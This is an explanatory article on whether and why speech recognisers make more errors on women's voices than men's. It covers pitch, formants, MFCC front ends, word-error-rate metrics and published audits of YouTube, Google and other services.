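# Gender differences in speech recognition: pitch, timbre and error rates for women's voices

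## Voices, speech recognisers and error rates

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns speech into text. It captions videos and meetings, takes dictation, and lets people talk to their phones. Its accuracy depends heavily on the speech it receives. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), reports that around 2023–24 systems misrecognised 1.4% of words in clean recordings of English audiobooks and 25.5% in dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Accuracy also varies with the speaker's accent, dialect and age. Researchers have also compared women with men and, where they found a difference, asked whether the pitch and timbre of the voice caused it.

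### Pitch, formants and voice quality

Phoneticians model the voice as a source followed by a filter. *Rethinking the frequency code*, a review of how voices convey body size, describes the simplest form of this model. The source is the pair of vocal folds in the larynx, which open and close as air from the lungs pushes past them. The number of vibrations per second is the fundamental frequency, or f0, measured in hertz, and listeners hear it as pitch. The filter is the vocal tract, the passage from the larynx to the lips, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others.

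Vibrating vocal folds produce more than a single tone. *How Do Computers Understand Human Speech* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) explains that a perfectly steady vowel would have energy at every multiple of f0. These multiples are called harmonics. A voice at 100 Hz has harmonics at 100, 200, 300 Hz and so on, while a voice at 200 Hz has them twice as far apart, at 200, 400, 600 Hz and so on.

The resonant frequencies of the vocal tract are its formants. Speakers move them by shifting the tongue, jaw and lips, and their positions are the main difference between one vowel and another, "ee" and "ah" for instance. Their overall height depends on the length of the tract. Cartei, Cowles and Reby (2012), in *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers*, use the usual approximation, a uniform tube closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips. In such a tube formant number i lies at

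Fi = (2i − 1) × c / 4L

where c is the speed of sound (about 350 metres per second in the vocal tract) and L is the length of the tube. They give average lengths of 18 cm for men and 15 cm for women. The formula then puts a man's first three formants at about 486, 1,458 and 2,431 Hz and a woman's at 583, 1,750 and 2,917 Hz, 20% higher throughout. Real vowels are less regular. When the same researchers recorded British students saying nine English vowels, the women's average first formant was 37% above the men's, the second 19% and the third only 12%.

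Timbre distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and loudness. Much of it comes from formants, and the rest comes from voice quality, the way the vocal folds vibrate. In normal voice, the folds vibrate regularly. In breathy voice, they close incompletely and air leaks through. In creaky voice, or vocal fry, they vibrate intermittently and irregularly. According to *Vocal Fry May Undermine the Success of Young Women*, speakers typically produce vocal fry when they drop to their lowest possible pitch, which is why phoneticians often exclude creaky stretches before averaging a speaker's f0.

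Sydney Voice Lab's *Acoustic Analysis Normative Data Reference Sheet* (2025) gives a mean adult pitch of 115 Hz for men and 199 Hz for women, with standard deviations of 21 and 28 Hz. The figures come from *Speaking Fundamental Frequencies of Adult Speakers of Australian English* (2022), which analysed 244 women and 135 men, aged 18 to 60, reading a passage aloud. If each group follows a normal distribution, about 95% of men fall between 73 and 157 Hz and about 95% of women between 143 and 255 Hz. These ranges overlap from 143 to 157 Hz, and a dividing line at 151 Hz would misclassify roughly 4% of each group. Some commonly quoted ranges do not overlap, such as the 85 to 155 Hz for men and 165 to 255 Hz for women repeated in *Voice analytics in the wild*.

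Formants separate women from men less clearly than f0 does. He, Tang and Xian (2026), in *Acoustic and perceptual evidence relevant to sexual selection in human voice dimorphism*, recorded 40 women and 40 men reading Mandarin. The women's f0 was 97.5 Hz higher, a difference of about four standard deviations. The average spacing between formants was also wider in women, by 196 Hz for the vowel "ee" and 154 Hz for "oo". For "ah" the estimated difference was only 66 Hz, and its uncertainty range included zero.

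### Anatomy and habit

Part of the difference is anatomical. At puberty, testosterone enlarges the male larynx and lengthens the vocal folds. Cartei and colleagues give their length as about 16 mm in men and 10 mm in women, and longer folds vibrate more slowly. Men's vocal tracts are also longer, partly because men are taller and partly because the male larynx descends further in the throat.

Speech habits account for the rest of the difference between male and female voices, and they start early. In *Gendered speech development in early childhood*, Wong, Koeppe and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of 110 children at ages 3 and 5. Children assigned male at birth already differed from those assigned female in the overall height of their vowel formants and the average frequency of their "s". Anatomy cannot account for this, because children's vocal tracts show no consistent sex difference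 before about age 8. Among adults, the male–female difference in formants also varies between languages by more than body size can explain. Wong and colleagues also cite several studies in which women, as a group, spoke English more clearly than men, a habit that could plausibly help a speech recogniser whatever the pitch of the voice.

Adults can change their pitch and formants at will. Cartei and colleagues asked 32 people to read aloud normally, then to sound as masculine and as feminine as possible. On single words, the women's average f0 was 202 Hz normally, 186 Hz when they tried to sound masculine and 257 Hz when they tried to sound feminine. The men's fell only slightly, from 108 Hz to 103 Hz, when they tried to sound masculine, but rose to 152 Hz when they tried to sound feminine, which is inside the overlap between the Australian ranges. Formants mostly moved in the same directions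 as pitch.

People also change pitch when they change language. Passoni, de Leeuw and Levon (2022), in *Bilinguals Produce Pitch Range Differently in Their Two Languages*, had 41 Japanese-English bilinguals read the same sentences in both languages. Both women and men spoke English at a higher pitch than Japanese, by about 15 Hz in London and 9 Hz in Tokyo. Anatomy doesn't explain the difference, since the same people spoke both languages. Several earlier studies had found that Japanese was higher, at least for women, so it is unsettled which language bilinguals speak at a higher pitch.

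Newspapers write about creaky voice, which many people believe is becoming more common, especially among young American women (Dallaston and Docherty, 2020, *The quantitative prevalence of creaky voice (vocal fry) in varieties of English*). Such beliefs are often based on small samples. Most studies of creaky and similar voice qualities in American English had fewer than 50 participants, according to *Using Crowd-Sourced Speech Data to Study Socially Constrained Variation in Nonmodal Phonation*.

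Averages for women and men describe many transgender and non-binary speakers poorly. Rosi and McGettigan (2025), in *Voice gender diversity*, reviewed 45 recent studies and found that these speakers' voices often fell between the two binary categories, either in acoustic measurements or as judged by listeners. *Acoustic Measures of Brazilian Transgender Women's Voices* reports a mean f0 on a held vowel of 159 Hz for 30 transgender women and 192 Hz for 31 cisgender women (women whose gender matches the sex assigned to them at birth). In *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers*, non-binary speakers reading aloud averaged 157 Hz, compared with 189 Hz for women and 123 Hz for men. Their standard deviation was 51 Hz, nearly double that of either other group, so the average is a poor predictor of any one speaker's f0. Hormone treatment can change some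 features of a voice without changing others. Testosterone thickens the vocal folds and lowers f0, but it should not affect how a person pronounces "s". A label of "female" or "male" on a test recording is therefore only a rough guide to how the voice sounds.

### Two recogniser designs

A recogniser first splits the recording into short overlapping frames, typically starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. It then computes a compact description of each frame's spectrum, which can reflect both f0 and formants. The later steps depend on the recogniser's design.

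*No Need for a Lexicon* (2017) describes the older design, which divides the work among a chain of separate parts. An acoustic model maps the frames to phones, the individual speech sounds, taking account of neighbouring sounds. A hand-maintained pronunciation dictionary maps sequences of phones to words. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, giving "call her back" a higher probability than the similar-sounding "collar back". Developers train the acoustic and language models separately, and the program then searches for the sentence with the best combined score from all the parts. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023), a survey of the field, calls this the classical architecture. Its acoustic models use hidden Markov models, which describe statistically how one sound follows another.

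*Which words are hard to recognize* (Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning, 2010) analysed two speech recognisers of the classical design from 2004, one from SRI International and its partners and one from Cambridge. Both were among the four best single research systems of their day. They explicitly accounted for differences between women's and men's voices by using gender-dependent acoustic models (separate models for women and men) and correcting for differences in vocal tract length between speakers. They still had word error rates of 18.8% and 17.0% on telephone conversations.

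An end-to-end recogniser replaces the chain with a single neural network, which developers train on recordings paired with transcripts. In one version that Jurafsky and Martin describe, an encoder turns the frames into a shorter sequence of internal representations, and a decoder writes out the text one letter or word fragment at a time. OpenAI's Whisper uses this design, which needs no dictionary. Developers usually don't build a separate model for women, so the network learns how to handle differences between women's and men's voices from its training recordings. This makes faults harder to trace than in the older design, where researchers could examine the acoustic model and the language model separately.

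### Word error rate and the gender gap

To score a recogniser, researchers align its output with a human transcript and count the words it substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). The word error rate, or WER, is

WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / R

where R is the number of words in the transcript. Suppose a speaker says "the nurse said that she would call back on Monday", which is ten words, and the recogniser returns "the purse said she would call me back on Monday". It has substituted "purse" for "nurse", deleted "that" and inserted "me". Three errors in ten words make a WER of 30%. Since insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%. Every error also weighs the same: the missing "that" costs as much as the wrong "purse", though a reader would barely notice it.

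Scoring conventions can affect a comparison between groups. The standard method that Goldwater and colleagues followed doesn't count it as an error when a recogniser leaves out an "um", but does when it mistakes an "um" for a word. If men hesitate more than women in a set of recordings, such a rule will change the two groups' error rates by different amounts.

The gender gap is women's WER minus men's WER. A positive gap means that the recogniser does worse on women, a negative one that it does worse on men. This is the absolute gap, in percentage points. The relative gap divides it by the men's rate:

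relative gap = 100 × (women's WER − men's WER) / men's WER

Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, use the relative form because they compare many languages, and a recogniser's ordinary error rate differs greatly from one language to the next. But equal relative gaps can affect users very differently. When men's WER is 2%, a relative gap of 10% puts women's at 2.2%, or two extra wrong words in a thousand. When men's WER is 20%, the same relative gap puts women's at 22%, or twenty extra wrong words in a thousand.

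The relative gap is also asymmetric. It is +100% when women's error rate is double men's, but −50% when men's is double women's. Averaging these two cases gives +25%, an apparent disadvantage for women, even though the error rates are simply reversed. Averages of relative gaps over many languages can be skewed in the same way.

In *No Pitch Left Behind*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023) trained an end-to-end recogniser on TED talks and tested it on two further sets of talks. The table shows their results beside the two invented examples.

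| Test speech | Men's WER | Women's WER | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy speech (invented) | 2.0% | 2.2% | +0.2 points | +10% |
| Hard speech (invented) | 20.0% | 22.0% | +2.0 points | +10% |
| Set of 12 TED talks | 6.59% | 8.72% | +2.13 points | +32% |
| Set of 27 TED talks | 10.79% | 8.51% | −2.28 points | −21% |

The same recogniser did clearly worse on women in one test and on men in the other. Fucci and colleagues suspect that accents explain the difference. Ten of the twelve speakers in the smaller set were American, while the men in the larger set had accents ranging from Northern European to Kenyan. With so few speakers, a gender gap can easily reflect the particular speakers in the test rather than their gender.

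Published studies split in much the same way, which is why the question is contested. Attanasio and colleagues found gaps in both directions across 19 languages, and the earlier work they survey includes English and French tests that favoured men and English and Dutch tests that favoured women. Researchers who find women worse off often blame the smaller share of women's speech in training data, while those who find men worse off point to men's more frequent hesitations and more casual speech. A shortage of women's recordings could raise women's error rates because of pitch, if a network is trained on few high voices, whereas hesitation would raise men's error rates at any pitch.

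## How pitch and timbre can affect a recogniser

The later stages of a recogniser work on a short list of numbers for each frame, not directly on the sound. Pitch or timbre can therefore cause errors only by changing those numbers in ways that the later stages handle badly.

### From waveform to MFCCs

The front end is the part of a recogniser that computes these numbers. The one used in *On the Use of Pitch Normalization for Improving Children's Speech Recognition* (Sinha and Ghai, 2009) is typical of the classical kind. It first boosts the high frequencies, which are weak in vowels, by subtracting 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample of the waveform. Then it cuts the waveform into overlapping 25-millisecond frames and tapers the ends of each so that the cuts don't add false frequencies. A frame holds three vibrations of the vocal folds at a pitch of 120 Hz, and five and a half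 at 220 Hz.

A Fourier transform turns each frame into a spectrum, the strength of the sound at each frequency. In a vowel, the harmonics appear as a row of narrow peaks. The smooth curve over the tops of these peaks is the spectral envelope, and its broad humps are the formants. A recogniser needs the envelope to tell one vowel from another. In English, the exact positions of the peaks, which depend on pitch, are much less useful.

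Next comes the mel filterbank. The mel scale approximates how people judge pitch, so that equal steps in mels sound about equally large. *Speaker Identification using MFCC-Domain Support Vector Machine* (2010) gives the usual conversion from a frequency f in hertz:

mel(f) = 2595 × log10(1 + f/700)

On the mel scale, 1,000 Hz equals 1,000 mels. The scale is close to linear below that point and close to logarithmic above it. The filters are triangular and evenly spaced in mels, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. Each filter sums the energy in its band, giving the most weight to the middle, and the front end takes the logarithm of the total.

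Many neural recognisers stop here. The network that Fucci and colleagues trained on TED talks receives the logarithms of 80 filter energies for each frame. Classical recognisers usually add one more step, a discrete cosine transform, to obtain mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). Davis and Mermelstein introduced these in 1980, according to *Using NLP to analyze whether customer statements comply with their inner belief* (2021). With M filters whose energies are E1 to EM, coefficient number n is

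Cn = Σ log(Em) × cos(πn(m − ½)/M), summed over m = 1 to M

C0 reflects overall loudness and C1 the balance between low and high frequencies. Each further coefficient describes a finer ripple across the filterbank. Sinha and Ghai kept only C0 to C12. They added each coefficient's rate of change and the rate of change of that rate, giving 39 numbers per frame.

Dropping the higher coefficients smooths the spectrum. Harmonics make fine ripples and formants make broad ones, so in principle the filterbank and the truncation together remove pitch and keep the envelope. In practice they do this imperfectly, for reasons that lie in both the voice and the filters, so pitch can still affect a recogniser that uses MFCCs.

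### Fewer harmonics in a high voice

A steady vowel has energy only at its harmonics, so its spectrum shows the envelope only at multiples of f0. In the 300 to 3,400 Hz band of a traditional telephone line, a voice at 120 Hz has 26 harmonics, from 360 to 3,360 Hz. A voice at 220 Hz has 14, from 440 to 3,300 Hz, so it provides about half as many measurements of the vocal tract's effect on the sound.

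de Cheveigne and Kawahara (1998), in *A Model of Vowel Perception based on Missing Feature Theory*, treat this as a sampling problem. By the sampling theorem, measurements f0 hertz apart can capture only ripples in the envelope that are wider than twice f0. That limit is 240 Hz for the 120 Hz voice and 440 Hz for the 220 Hz voice. When they reconstructed the envelope of an "ah" from its harmonics, they lost little at 100 Hz. At 200 Hz a strong false ripple appeared, and at 300 Hz the first two formants had vanished from the curve. Smoothing can't bring back the missing detail. In their words, it replaces "incomplete but correct" data with data that are "complete but incorrect".

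The same problem appears in the timing of the vibrations. Each pulse from the vocal folds sets off ringing in the vocal tract, which then fades. The next pulse comes after 8.3 milliseconds at 120 Hz but after only 4.5 milliseconds at 220 Hz, so at the higher pitch more of the ringing overlaps with the next pulse. *Glottal source estimation robustness* (2020) gives this overlap as the main reason women's voices are hard to analyse. It compared several methods of separating the vocal-fold signal from the effect of the vocal tract, and all of them became less accurate as pitch rose.

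How much this affects a recogniser depends on what it compares the vowel with. De Cheveigne and Kawahara built a simple vowel identifier that matched synthetic vowels, at pitches from 20 to 300 Hz, against stored envelopes of the five Japanese vowels. It always recognised "ah", though the match grew steadily worse as pitch rose. At high pitches it mistook "ee" for "oo". When they smoothed the stored envelopes to suit a voice at 200 Hz, "ee" matched correctly at that pitch but still failed at 300 Hz. They point out that the match would be perfect at every pitch if the identifier smoothed its stored envelopes to suit the pitch of each incoming vowel. So the errors came more from comparing a high voice with an unsuitable reference than from the missing detail. A recogniser with enough high voices in its training data might learn suitable references.

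People cope well with pitches far above those of ordinary speech. Friedrichs and Dellwo, in *Reorganization of the Auditory-Perceptual Space Across the Human Vocal Range*, recorded three German-speaking women with professional voice training producing eight vowels at pitches from 220 to 1,046 Hz. They computed each vowel's spectrum roughly as the inner ear would and measured how far apart similar vowels lay. The distances did not change significantly between 220 Hz and 440 Hz, which is more than twice the average woman's pitch, and began to shrink only from about 523 Hz. The study has no recordings below 220 Hz, so it cannot rule out that vowels become less distinct between a typical man's pitch and a typical woman's. It also left out any vowel that trained listeners identified correctly less than four times in five.

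Running speech also offers more evidence than a single steady vowel. As pitch rises and falls, the harmonics sweep across the envelope and reveal different parts of it in successive frames. *Vowels with missing formant peaks* notes that recognisers do not take formant values as input, and that the overall shape of the spectrum also helps to identify a vowel. In *Beyond bandlimited sampling of speech spectral envelope*, Kawahara, Morise and colleagues (2013) tried to recover detail beyond the limit that the harmonics impose by combining an estimate that adapts to the speaker's pitch with a mathematical model of the spectrum.

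### Filters that are too narrow to hide the harmonics

A filterbank can add a distortion of its own. Take 26 filters covering 0 to 8,000 Hz, which is 0 to 2,840 mels. The edges and centres of the filters divide this range into 27 equal steps of 105.2 mels, and each filter spans two steps. The lowest therefore runs from 0 to 210.4 mels, or from 0 to 144 Hz. With 80 filters there are 81 steps of 35.1 mels, and the lowest filter ends at only 45 Hz. Higher up, the filters widen:

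| Position of the filter | Width with 26 filters | Width with 80 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 144 Hz | 45 Hz |
| Centred on 500 Hz | 224 Hz | 75 Hz |
| Centred on 1,000 Hz | 318 Hz | 106 Hz |
| Centred on 2,500 Hz | 598 Hz | 199 Hz |

A filter narrower than the gap between two harmonics can fall between them and collect almost no energy, while its neighbour falls on a harmonic and collects a lot. The output then depends on the speaker's pitch as well as the vowel. With 26 filters, even the narrowest is wider than 120 Hz, so the harmonics of a 120 Hz voice largely blur together. For a 220 Hz voice, the filters below about 480 Hz are too narrow to blur the harmonics, and the first formants of "ee" and "oo" are in that range.

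With 80 filters, the harmonics of both voices stay separate up to about 1,200 Hz for the lower voice and 2,800 Hz for the higher one. The network receives traces of pitch from every speaker and has to learn from its training recordings to ignore them.

Sinha and Ghai measured the effect on MFCCs in vowels from TIMIT, a standard collection of read American English. They took about 2,000 frames of each vowel, at pitches of 75–100 Hz and of 200–250 Hz. The higher-numbered coefficients varied much more in the high-pitched group. They then calculated each frame's distance from the low-pitched group's average, scaled by that group's spread. The table gives the variance of these distances. Its last column covers the high-pitched recordings after software had lowered their pitch by 30%.

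| Vowel | 75–100 Hz | 200–250 Hz | Lowered to 140–175 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" as in "cat" | 61 | 2,553 | 283 |
| "ee" | 73 | 1,735 | 247 |
| "aw" | 39 | 1,196 | 130 |

Lowering the pitch removed 86% to 89% of the variance. Since the speakers and vowels were the same before and after, pitch rather than accent or style must account for most of the effect. Sinha and Ghai suspect that the filters are the cause, because the lowest were only about 100 Hz wide and the distortions in the smoothed spectrum appeared below 1,000 Hz.

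The comparison is extreme, however. It is like using a recogniser trained only on very deep voices, deeper than the average man's. When Sinha and Ghai trained a spoken-digit recogniser on both women and men, it had a WER of 0.43% on adults with pitches from 80 to 260 Hz. Recognising digits is easy, with only eleven possible words, but the MFCCs evidently worked for high-pitched adult voices too. The same recogniser did far worse on children.

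Other front ends react less to pitch. Ghai and Sinha (2011), in *A study on the effect of pitch on LPCC and PLPC features*, found no major effect of pitch on LPCCs, coefficients from a model that predicts each sample of the waveform from the samples before it. But after they adjusted the pitch of the children's test recordings, MFCCs gave the best recognition. *Pitch adaptive features for LVCSR* used recordings of meetings to test an analysis that adapts to the speaker's pitch. The resulting features varied less from speaker to speaker than ordinary MFCCs, and worked best in combination with a conventional analysis.

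### Formants and voice quality

Formants pose a different problem, because a high formant carries as much information as a low one but at a different frequency. In the tube model, the lowest resonance is c/4L because the longest wave that fits a tube closed at one end is four times the tube's length. Simpson (2009), in *Phonetic differences between male and female speech*, gives average vocal tract lengths of 17–18 cm for men and 14–14.5 cm for women. A 17.5 cm tube has its first resonance at 500 Hz, and a 14.5 cm tube has its first at about 603 Hz.

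On the mel scale, the first three formants of the two tubes differ by 93, 149 and 169 mels. In the bank of 26 filters, the woman's first formant lies about one filter higher than the man's, and her second and third lie about one and a half filters higher. In the bank of 80, her formants lie roughly three to five filters higher. If a recogniser were trained only on men's vowels, the energy in the woman's vowels would fall in higher filters than in the training data. Vocal tract length normalisation (VTLN) directly addresses this mismatch by stretching or compressing the frequency axis for each speaker.

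A single stretching factor cannot fully turn a woman's vowels into a man's. Simpson shows that each formant of each vowel needs a different factor. This may be partly because men have a proportionally longer pharynx, the part of the vocal tract behind the tongue. Women's vowels also cover a larger area when plotted by their first two formants, possibly because a man's tongue travels about 11% further between "ee" and "ah". A woman moving her tongue at the same speed can therefore reach more extreme positions in the same time. The wider spacing should make women's vowels easier to tell apart, which could give women an advantage in recognition.

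Breathy voice also changes the spectrum, because air leaking between the vocal folds makes a hiss that can cover weak harmonics at high frequencies. *Differences in voice quality between men and women* analysed recordings of 31 women and 24 men reading a text, and found more of this noise around the third formant in the women's voices. Simpson cites similar findings for British and American English. Anatomy may contribute, since the thinner female vocal folds never closed completely in one computer model. The noise can also help a recogniser, because it has no harmonics and fills the gaps between those of the voice. De Cheveigne and Kawahara point out that a whisper's spectrum follows the envelope more closely than a voiced vowel's does.

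In creaky voice, the pulses are slow and irregular. The slow rate would put the harmonics close together, but the irregularity blurs them. At 50 Hz the pulses are 20 milliseconds apart, so a frame contains only one or two of them and neighbouring frames can look quite different. One study of two varieties of British English, cited by Simpson, found more creaky voice among men than among women.

### Three explanations and their predictions

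These mechanisms support two explanations of a gender gap, and a third has nothing to do with the sound of the voice.

One explanation is that higher-pitched voices have fewer harmonics, so a recogniser usually has less evidence about a woman's vowels than a man's. If this is the main cause, error rates should be higher for women in every test and should rise with pitch among both women and men. More training data should not close the gap.

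Another possible explanation is a mismatch with the training data. About 70% of the speech segments that Fucci and colleagues used for training came from men, a share they consider typical of available data. A network can recognise high voices well but needs examples to learn how. If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink as women's share of the training data grows, and could reverse if women were the majority. Recognisers should also make more errors on unusually deep voices.

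The third possible explanation is speaking style. Women and men may differ in how often they hesitate, how fast they talk and how closely they keep to standard pronunciation. If so, the gap in error rates should depend on the kind of speech. It should shrink when everyone reads the same text carefully, and error rates should be higher for men in conversations where men hesitate more.

| Test | Lost information | Training mismatch | Speaking style |
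|---|---|---|---|
| Train on equal amounts of women's and men's speech | Gap remains | Gap shrinks or disappears | Gap remains |
| Raise the pitch of men's recordings | More errors | More errors if high voices are rare in training | No change |
| Lower the pitch of women's recordings | No improvement | Fewer errors | No change |
| Move from careful reading to conversation | Gap stays positive | Gap stays positive if training data are mostly male | Gap can change size or direction |

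Lowering the pitch of a recording is a particularly useful test because it cannot restore detail that was never in the voice. If errors fall, the recording already contained the information and the recogniser failed to use it. The cause could be the training data or a filterbank that smooths low voices better than high ones. Software that changes pitch can also damage the sound, so a small rise in errors after raising or lowering the pitch proves little.

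Ordinary recordings rarely let researchers tell these explanations apart. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) notes that groups of speakers differ in their words, style and recording channel as well as their voices. It uses synthetic speech instead, with the same 120 texts in 24 voices and ten speaking styles. This removes the differences in wording, but a synthetic voice may lack some of the habits that distinguish real women's speech from men's.

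The causes can also combine. Sparse harmonics could raise the error rate for women's voices a little and unbalanced training data could raise it more, while women's clearer speech could lower it by the same total. A gap near zero between women's and men's error rates would therefore not show that pitch has no effect.

### The claim that MFCCs are worse for women

In a 2018 blog post, Delip Rao, co-founder of the start-up R7 Speech Sciences, partly attributed women's higher error rates to the front end. According to Biometric Update's *Gender equality in speech recognition inherently challenging*, Rao argued that physical differences between women's and men's voices make it inherently difficult to train a system that recognises both equally well, and that common techniques such as MFCCs often make the problem worse. He expected large neural networks working directly on the waveform to help,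 given enough data and computing power.

Sinha and Ghai's vowel measurements support the narrower claim that high pitch disturbs MFCCs, and the width of the filters is a plausible reason. The disturbance depends on design choices that engineers can change, such as the number of filters and the type of features.

The evidence gives less support to the claim of an inherent disadvantage. If the claim were right, error rates would be higher for women wherever the same front end processes both women's and men's voices. Yet Fucci and colleagues' recogniser made more errors on women in one set of TED talks and on men in another, with the same filterbank and training. Their network takes filter energies rather than MFCCs, so the result does not test the final cosine transform, but it does bear on the narrow filters that Sinha and Ghai suspect, which come before that step. In a statement to The Daily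 Dot, Google cited 2015 research in which its recogniser had a 10% lower WER for women than for men. Clearer speech or easier accents could have outweighed an effect of pitch, so neither result shows that pitch is harmless. They do show that any inherent disadvantage is small enough for other differences between speakers to reverse.

In comments that Biometric Update repeated, Rachael Tatman, then a data analyst at the data science company Kaggle, said MFCCs are not inherently less effective for women's speech. Tatman's explanation was that women's voices give a slightly less robust signal, which noise from a fan or traffic masks more easily, and that would affect any front end. If this form of the lost-information explanation is right, the gap should widen as background noise increases.

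A direct test of Rao's claim would change only the front end, keeping the training data and network fixed, and measure the effect on the gender gap. *Cross-Cultural Bias in Mel-Scale Representations* (2026) uses this design to compare seven front ends, each in a system with 5 million parameters. It tests for unequal accuracy across 11 languages, on the hypothesis that the mel scale disadvantages speakers of tonal languages. The same comparison between women and men would show how much of a gender gap comes from the filters.

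## Tests of commercial speech recognition services

Outsiders can test a commercial speech recognition service only by playing recordings to it and comparing the text it returns with a careful human transcript, because they cannot swap its front end or inspect its training data. Researchers call this an audit, and it measures the accuracy that users get. Published audits disagree widely about women and men. An audit of YouTube's captions found an error rate 14 percentage points higher for women than for men, while an audit of five American services found that, among Black speakers, the rate was 11 points lower for women.

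### Dictation software and YouTube captions

*Gender affects speech recognition accuracy rates* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2007) describes a small early test by Syed Mahmood Ali and colleagues at the University of Maryland Medical Center. Five women and five men, all radiology residents, learned to use a commercial dictation system, and then each dictated the same ten reports, 2,123 words in all. The mean error rate was 10.0% for women and 8.2% for men. The researchers counted only inserted and deleted words, so these are not quite word error rates.

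Error rates varied far more among the residents than between men and women. Men's rates ran from 2.5% to 13.9% and women's from 1.5% to 20.6%, so both the lowest and the highest rates were women's. If these are averages for individual residents, leaving out the man and the woman with the highest rates shrinks the gap between the groups to 0.6 percentage points. Ten people are too few to show much about women and men in general, although the magazine calls the difference significant.

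The best-known figures are for YouTube's automatic captions, which use Google's speech recogniser. In 2016 Rachael Tatman, then a graduate researcher in linguistics at the University of Washington, hand-checked more than 1,500 captioned words from 50 videos and published the results in a blog post. On average, the captions correctly transcribed 47% of a woman's words and 60% of a man's, according to a summary by the Eticas Foundation. Larson quotes Tatman's effect size in *Research shows gender bias in Google’s voice recognition* as a Cohen's d of 0.7, meaning the two averages were 0.7 standard deviations apart. If a man and a woman were picked at random from the sample, the man would have the more accurate captions almost 70% of the time.

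*Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (Tatman, 2017), the academic study that followed, used a different sample and measured WER, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from the blog. It covered 80 speakers, eight women and eight men from each of five regions. All had posted "accent tag" videos, in which people describe their linguistic background and read out words whose pronunciation varies between dialects, such as "caramel", "aunt" and "pecan". WER averaged 51% for women and 37% for men, a statistically significant gap of 14 percentage points. The analysis accounted for each video's year, because YouTube generates captions soon after upload and its software had improved over the five years covered.

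The gap varied greatly between regions. The averages below come from a summary in *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System* (Jimenez and Kern, 2026).

| Region | Women's WER | Men's WER | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 60% | 27% | +33 points |
| Georgia (US) | 56% | 37% | +19 points |
| New England | 49% | 37% | +12 points |
| California | 38% | 30% | +8 points |
| Scotland | 52% | 55% | −3 points |

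Tatman names New Zealand and New England as the regions with the largest differences, although on these averages Georgia's difference is larger than New England's. New Zealand's sixteen speakers strongly affect the overall gap, which would be 9 points across the other four regions alone.

The error rates are high because the speakers read words from a list, which gave the language model no context for guessing them, and the list's designers had picked words with several possible pronunciations. The study is therefore a severe test of how well the captioning system handles pronunciation, but a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary videos. Tatman thought unbalanced training data was a more likely cause of the gender gap than anything inherent in women's voices. Some earlier recognisers had been more accurate for women, and shifting the pitch of one woman's recording up and down had made no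 significant difference to YouTube's captions.

### Google's reply

In a statement that Larson quotes, Google objected that the 2016 blog post used a relatively small sample and did not explain how Tatman had chosen the videos or how many speakers they contained. Google added that it trained its recogniser on speakers of different genders, ages and accents.

The company also cited a 10% lower WER for women, a figure from *Large Vocabulary Automatic Speech Recognition for Children*, a 2015 paper by Liao, Pundak and colleagues about the recogniser for Google's YouTube Kids app. Three people listened to each of about 28,000 spoken searches and judged whether the speaker was a man, a woman or a child. Men made 62% of the searches and women 25%. Liao and colleagues note that the conventional view is that recognition works better for men, and that they found the opposite. Since the overall WER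 on this test was about 13%, the 10% is presumably a relative difference, equal to a little over one percentage point.

Google's test was much larger than Tatman's and used speech from real customers, but it has two weaknesses as a defence of YouTube's captions. The recordings were short searches, not videos, and Google had trained the recogniser on an unusual mixture of voices. Of the 4.5 million training recordings, 1.9 million came from a set chosen to represent children, and the paper describes half of the training data as high-pitched. If gender gaps come from a mismatch with the training data, such a recogniser should recognise women's speech well.

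Results by pitch also fit the mismatch explanation. Error rates were fairly flat from about 100 to 300 Hz, which covers most women and men, and rose for the very low and very high voices that were rare in training. Recognition was "surprisingly bad" when the listeners disagreed about whether they were hearing a man or a woman. Those recordings made up 2.5% of the test and count towards neither group's average, so the comparison leaves out some of the speakers with the highest error rates.

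In a follow-up, *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech*, Tatman and Kasten (2017) tested YouTube's captions and Microsoft's Bing Speech on four dialects of American English. Neither service had a reliably different WER for women and men. YouTube's error rates did differ by dialect and race, and were lowest for white speakers and for speakers of General American. This doesn't prove that the services were equally accurate for women and men, but it does mean that the +14-point gap from the accent videos cannot be assumed to hold for YouTube's captions in general.

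### Interviews, talks and lectures

When people speak in their own words, commercial services have mostly done worse on men. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 4,282 snippets, averaging 17 seconds each, from interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. Their main finding was that the average WER across the five services was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

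Men had higher error rates than women among both Black and white speakers. The average was 41% for Black men, 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women. Because Black women still had a much higher error rate than white men, comparing all women with all men would hide the largest differences in the data.

Koenecke and colleagues matched Black speakers with white speakers of similar age and the same gender, but they did not match women with men. To check the gender result, they ran regressions that controlled for age and snippet length, and again found a wider gender gap among Black speakers. Dialect may explain part of this gap. In a sample of 150 snippets, a linguist counted features of African American Vernacular English, such as "he a pastor" for "he's a pastor". Men used 0.13 such features per word and women 0.096, and snippets with more of them tended to have more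 errors. The researchers also cite the common explanation that men talk more informally.

In *Fair or Fare?* (2024), Dubois, Holliday and colleagues tested seven platforms on TED talks by 548 men and 298 women. They uploaded the talks to YouTube, Facebook and Microsoft Stream, and played them into meetings on Zoom, BlueJeans, Webex and Google Meet through a virtual cable, so that no loudspeaker or microphone could distort the sound. The average word error rate was 7.6% for men and 5.9% for women. The rate was higher for men on all seven platforms, by between 1.1 percentage points (Webex) and 2.7 (Google Meet), with YouTube at 2.1. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for race, first language and speaking rate.

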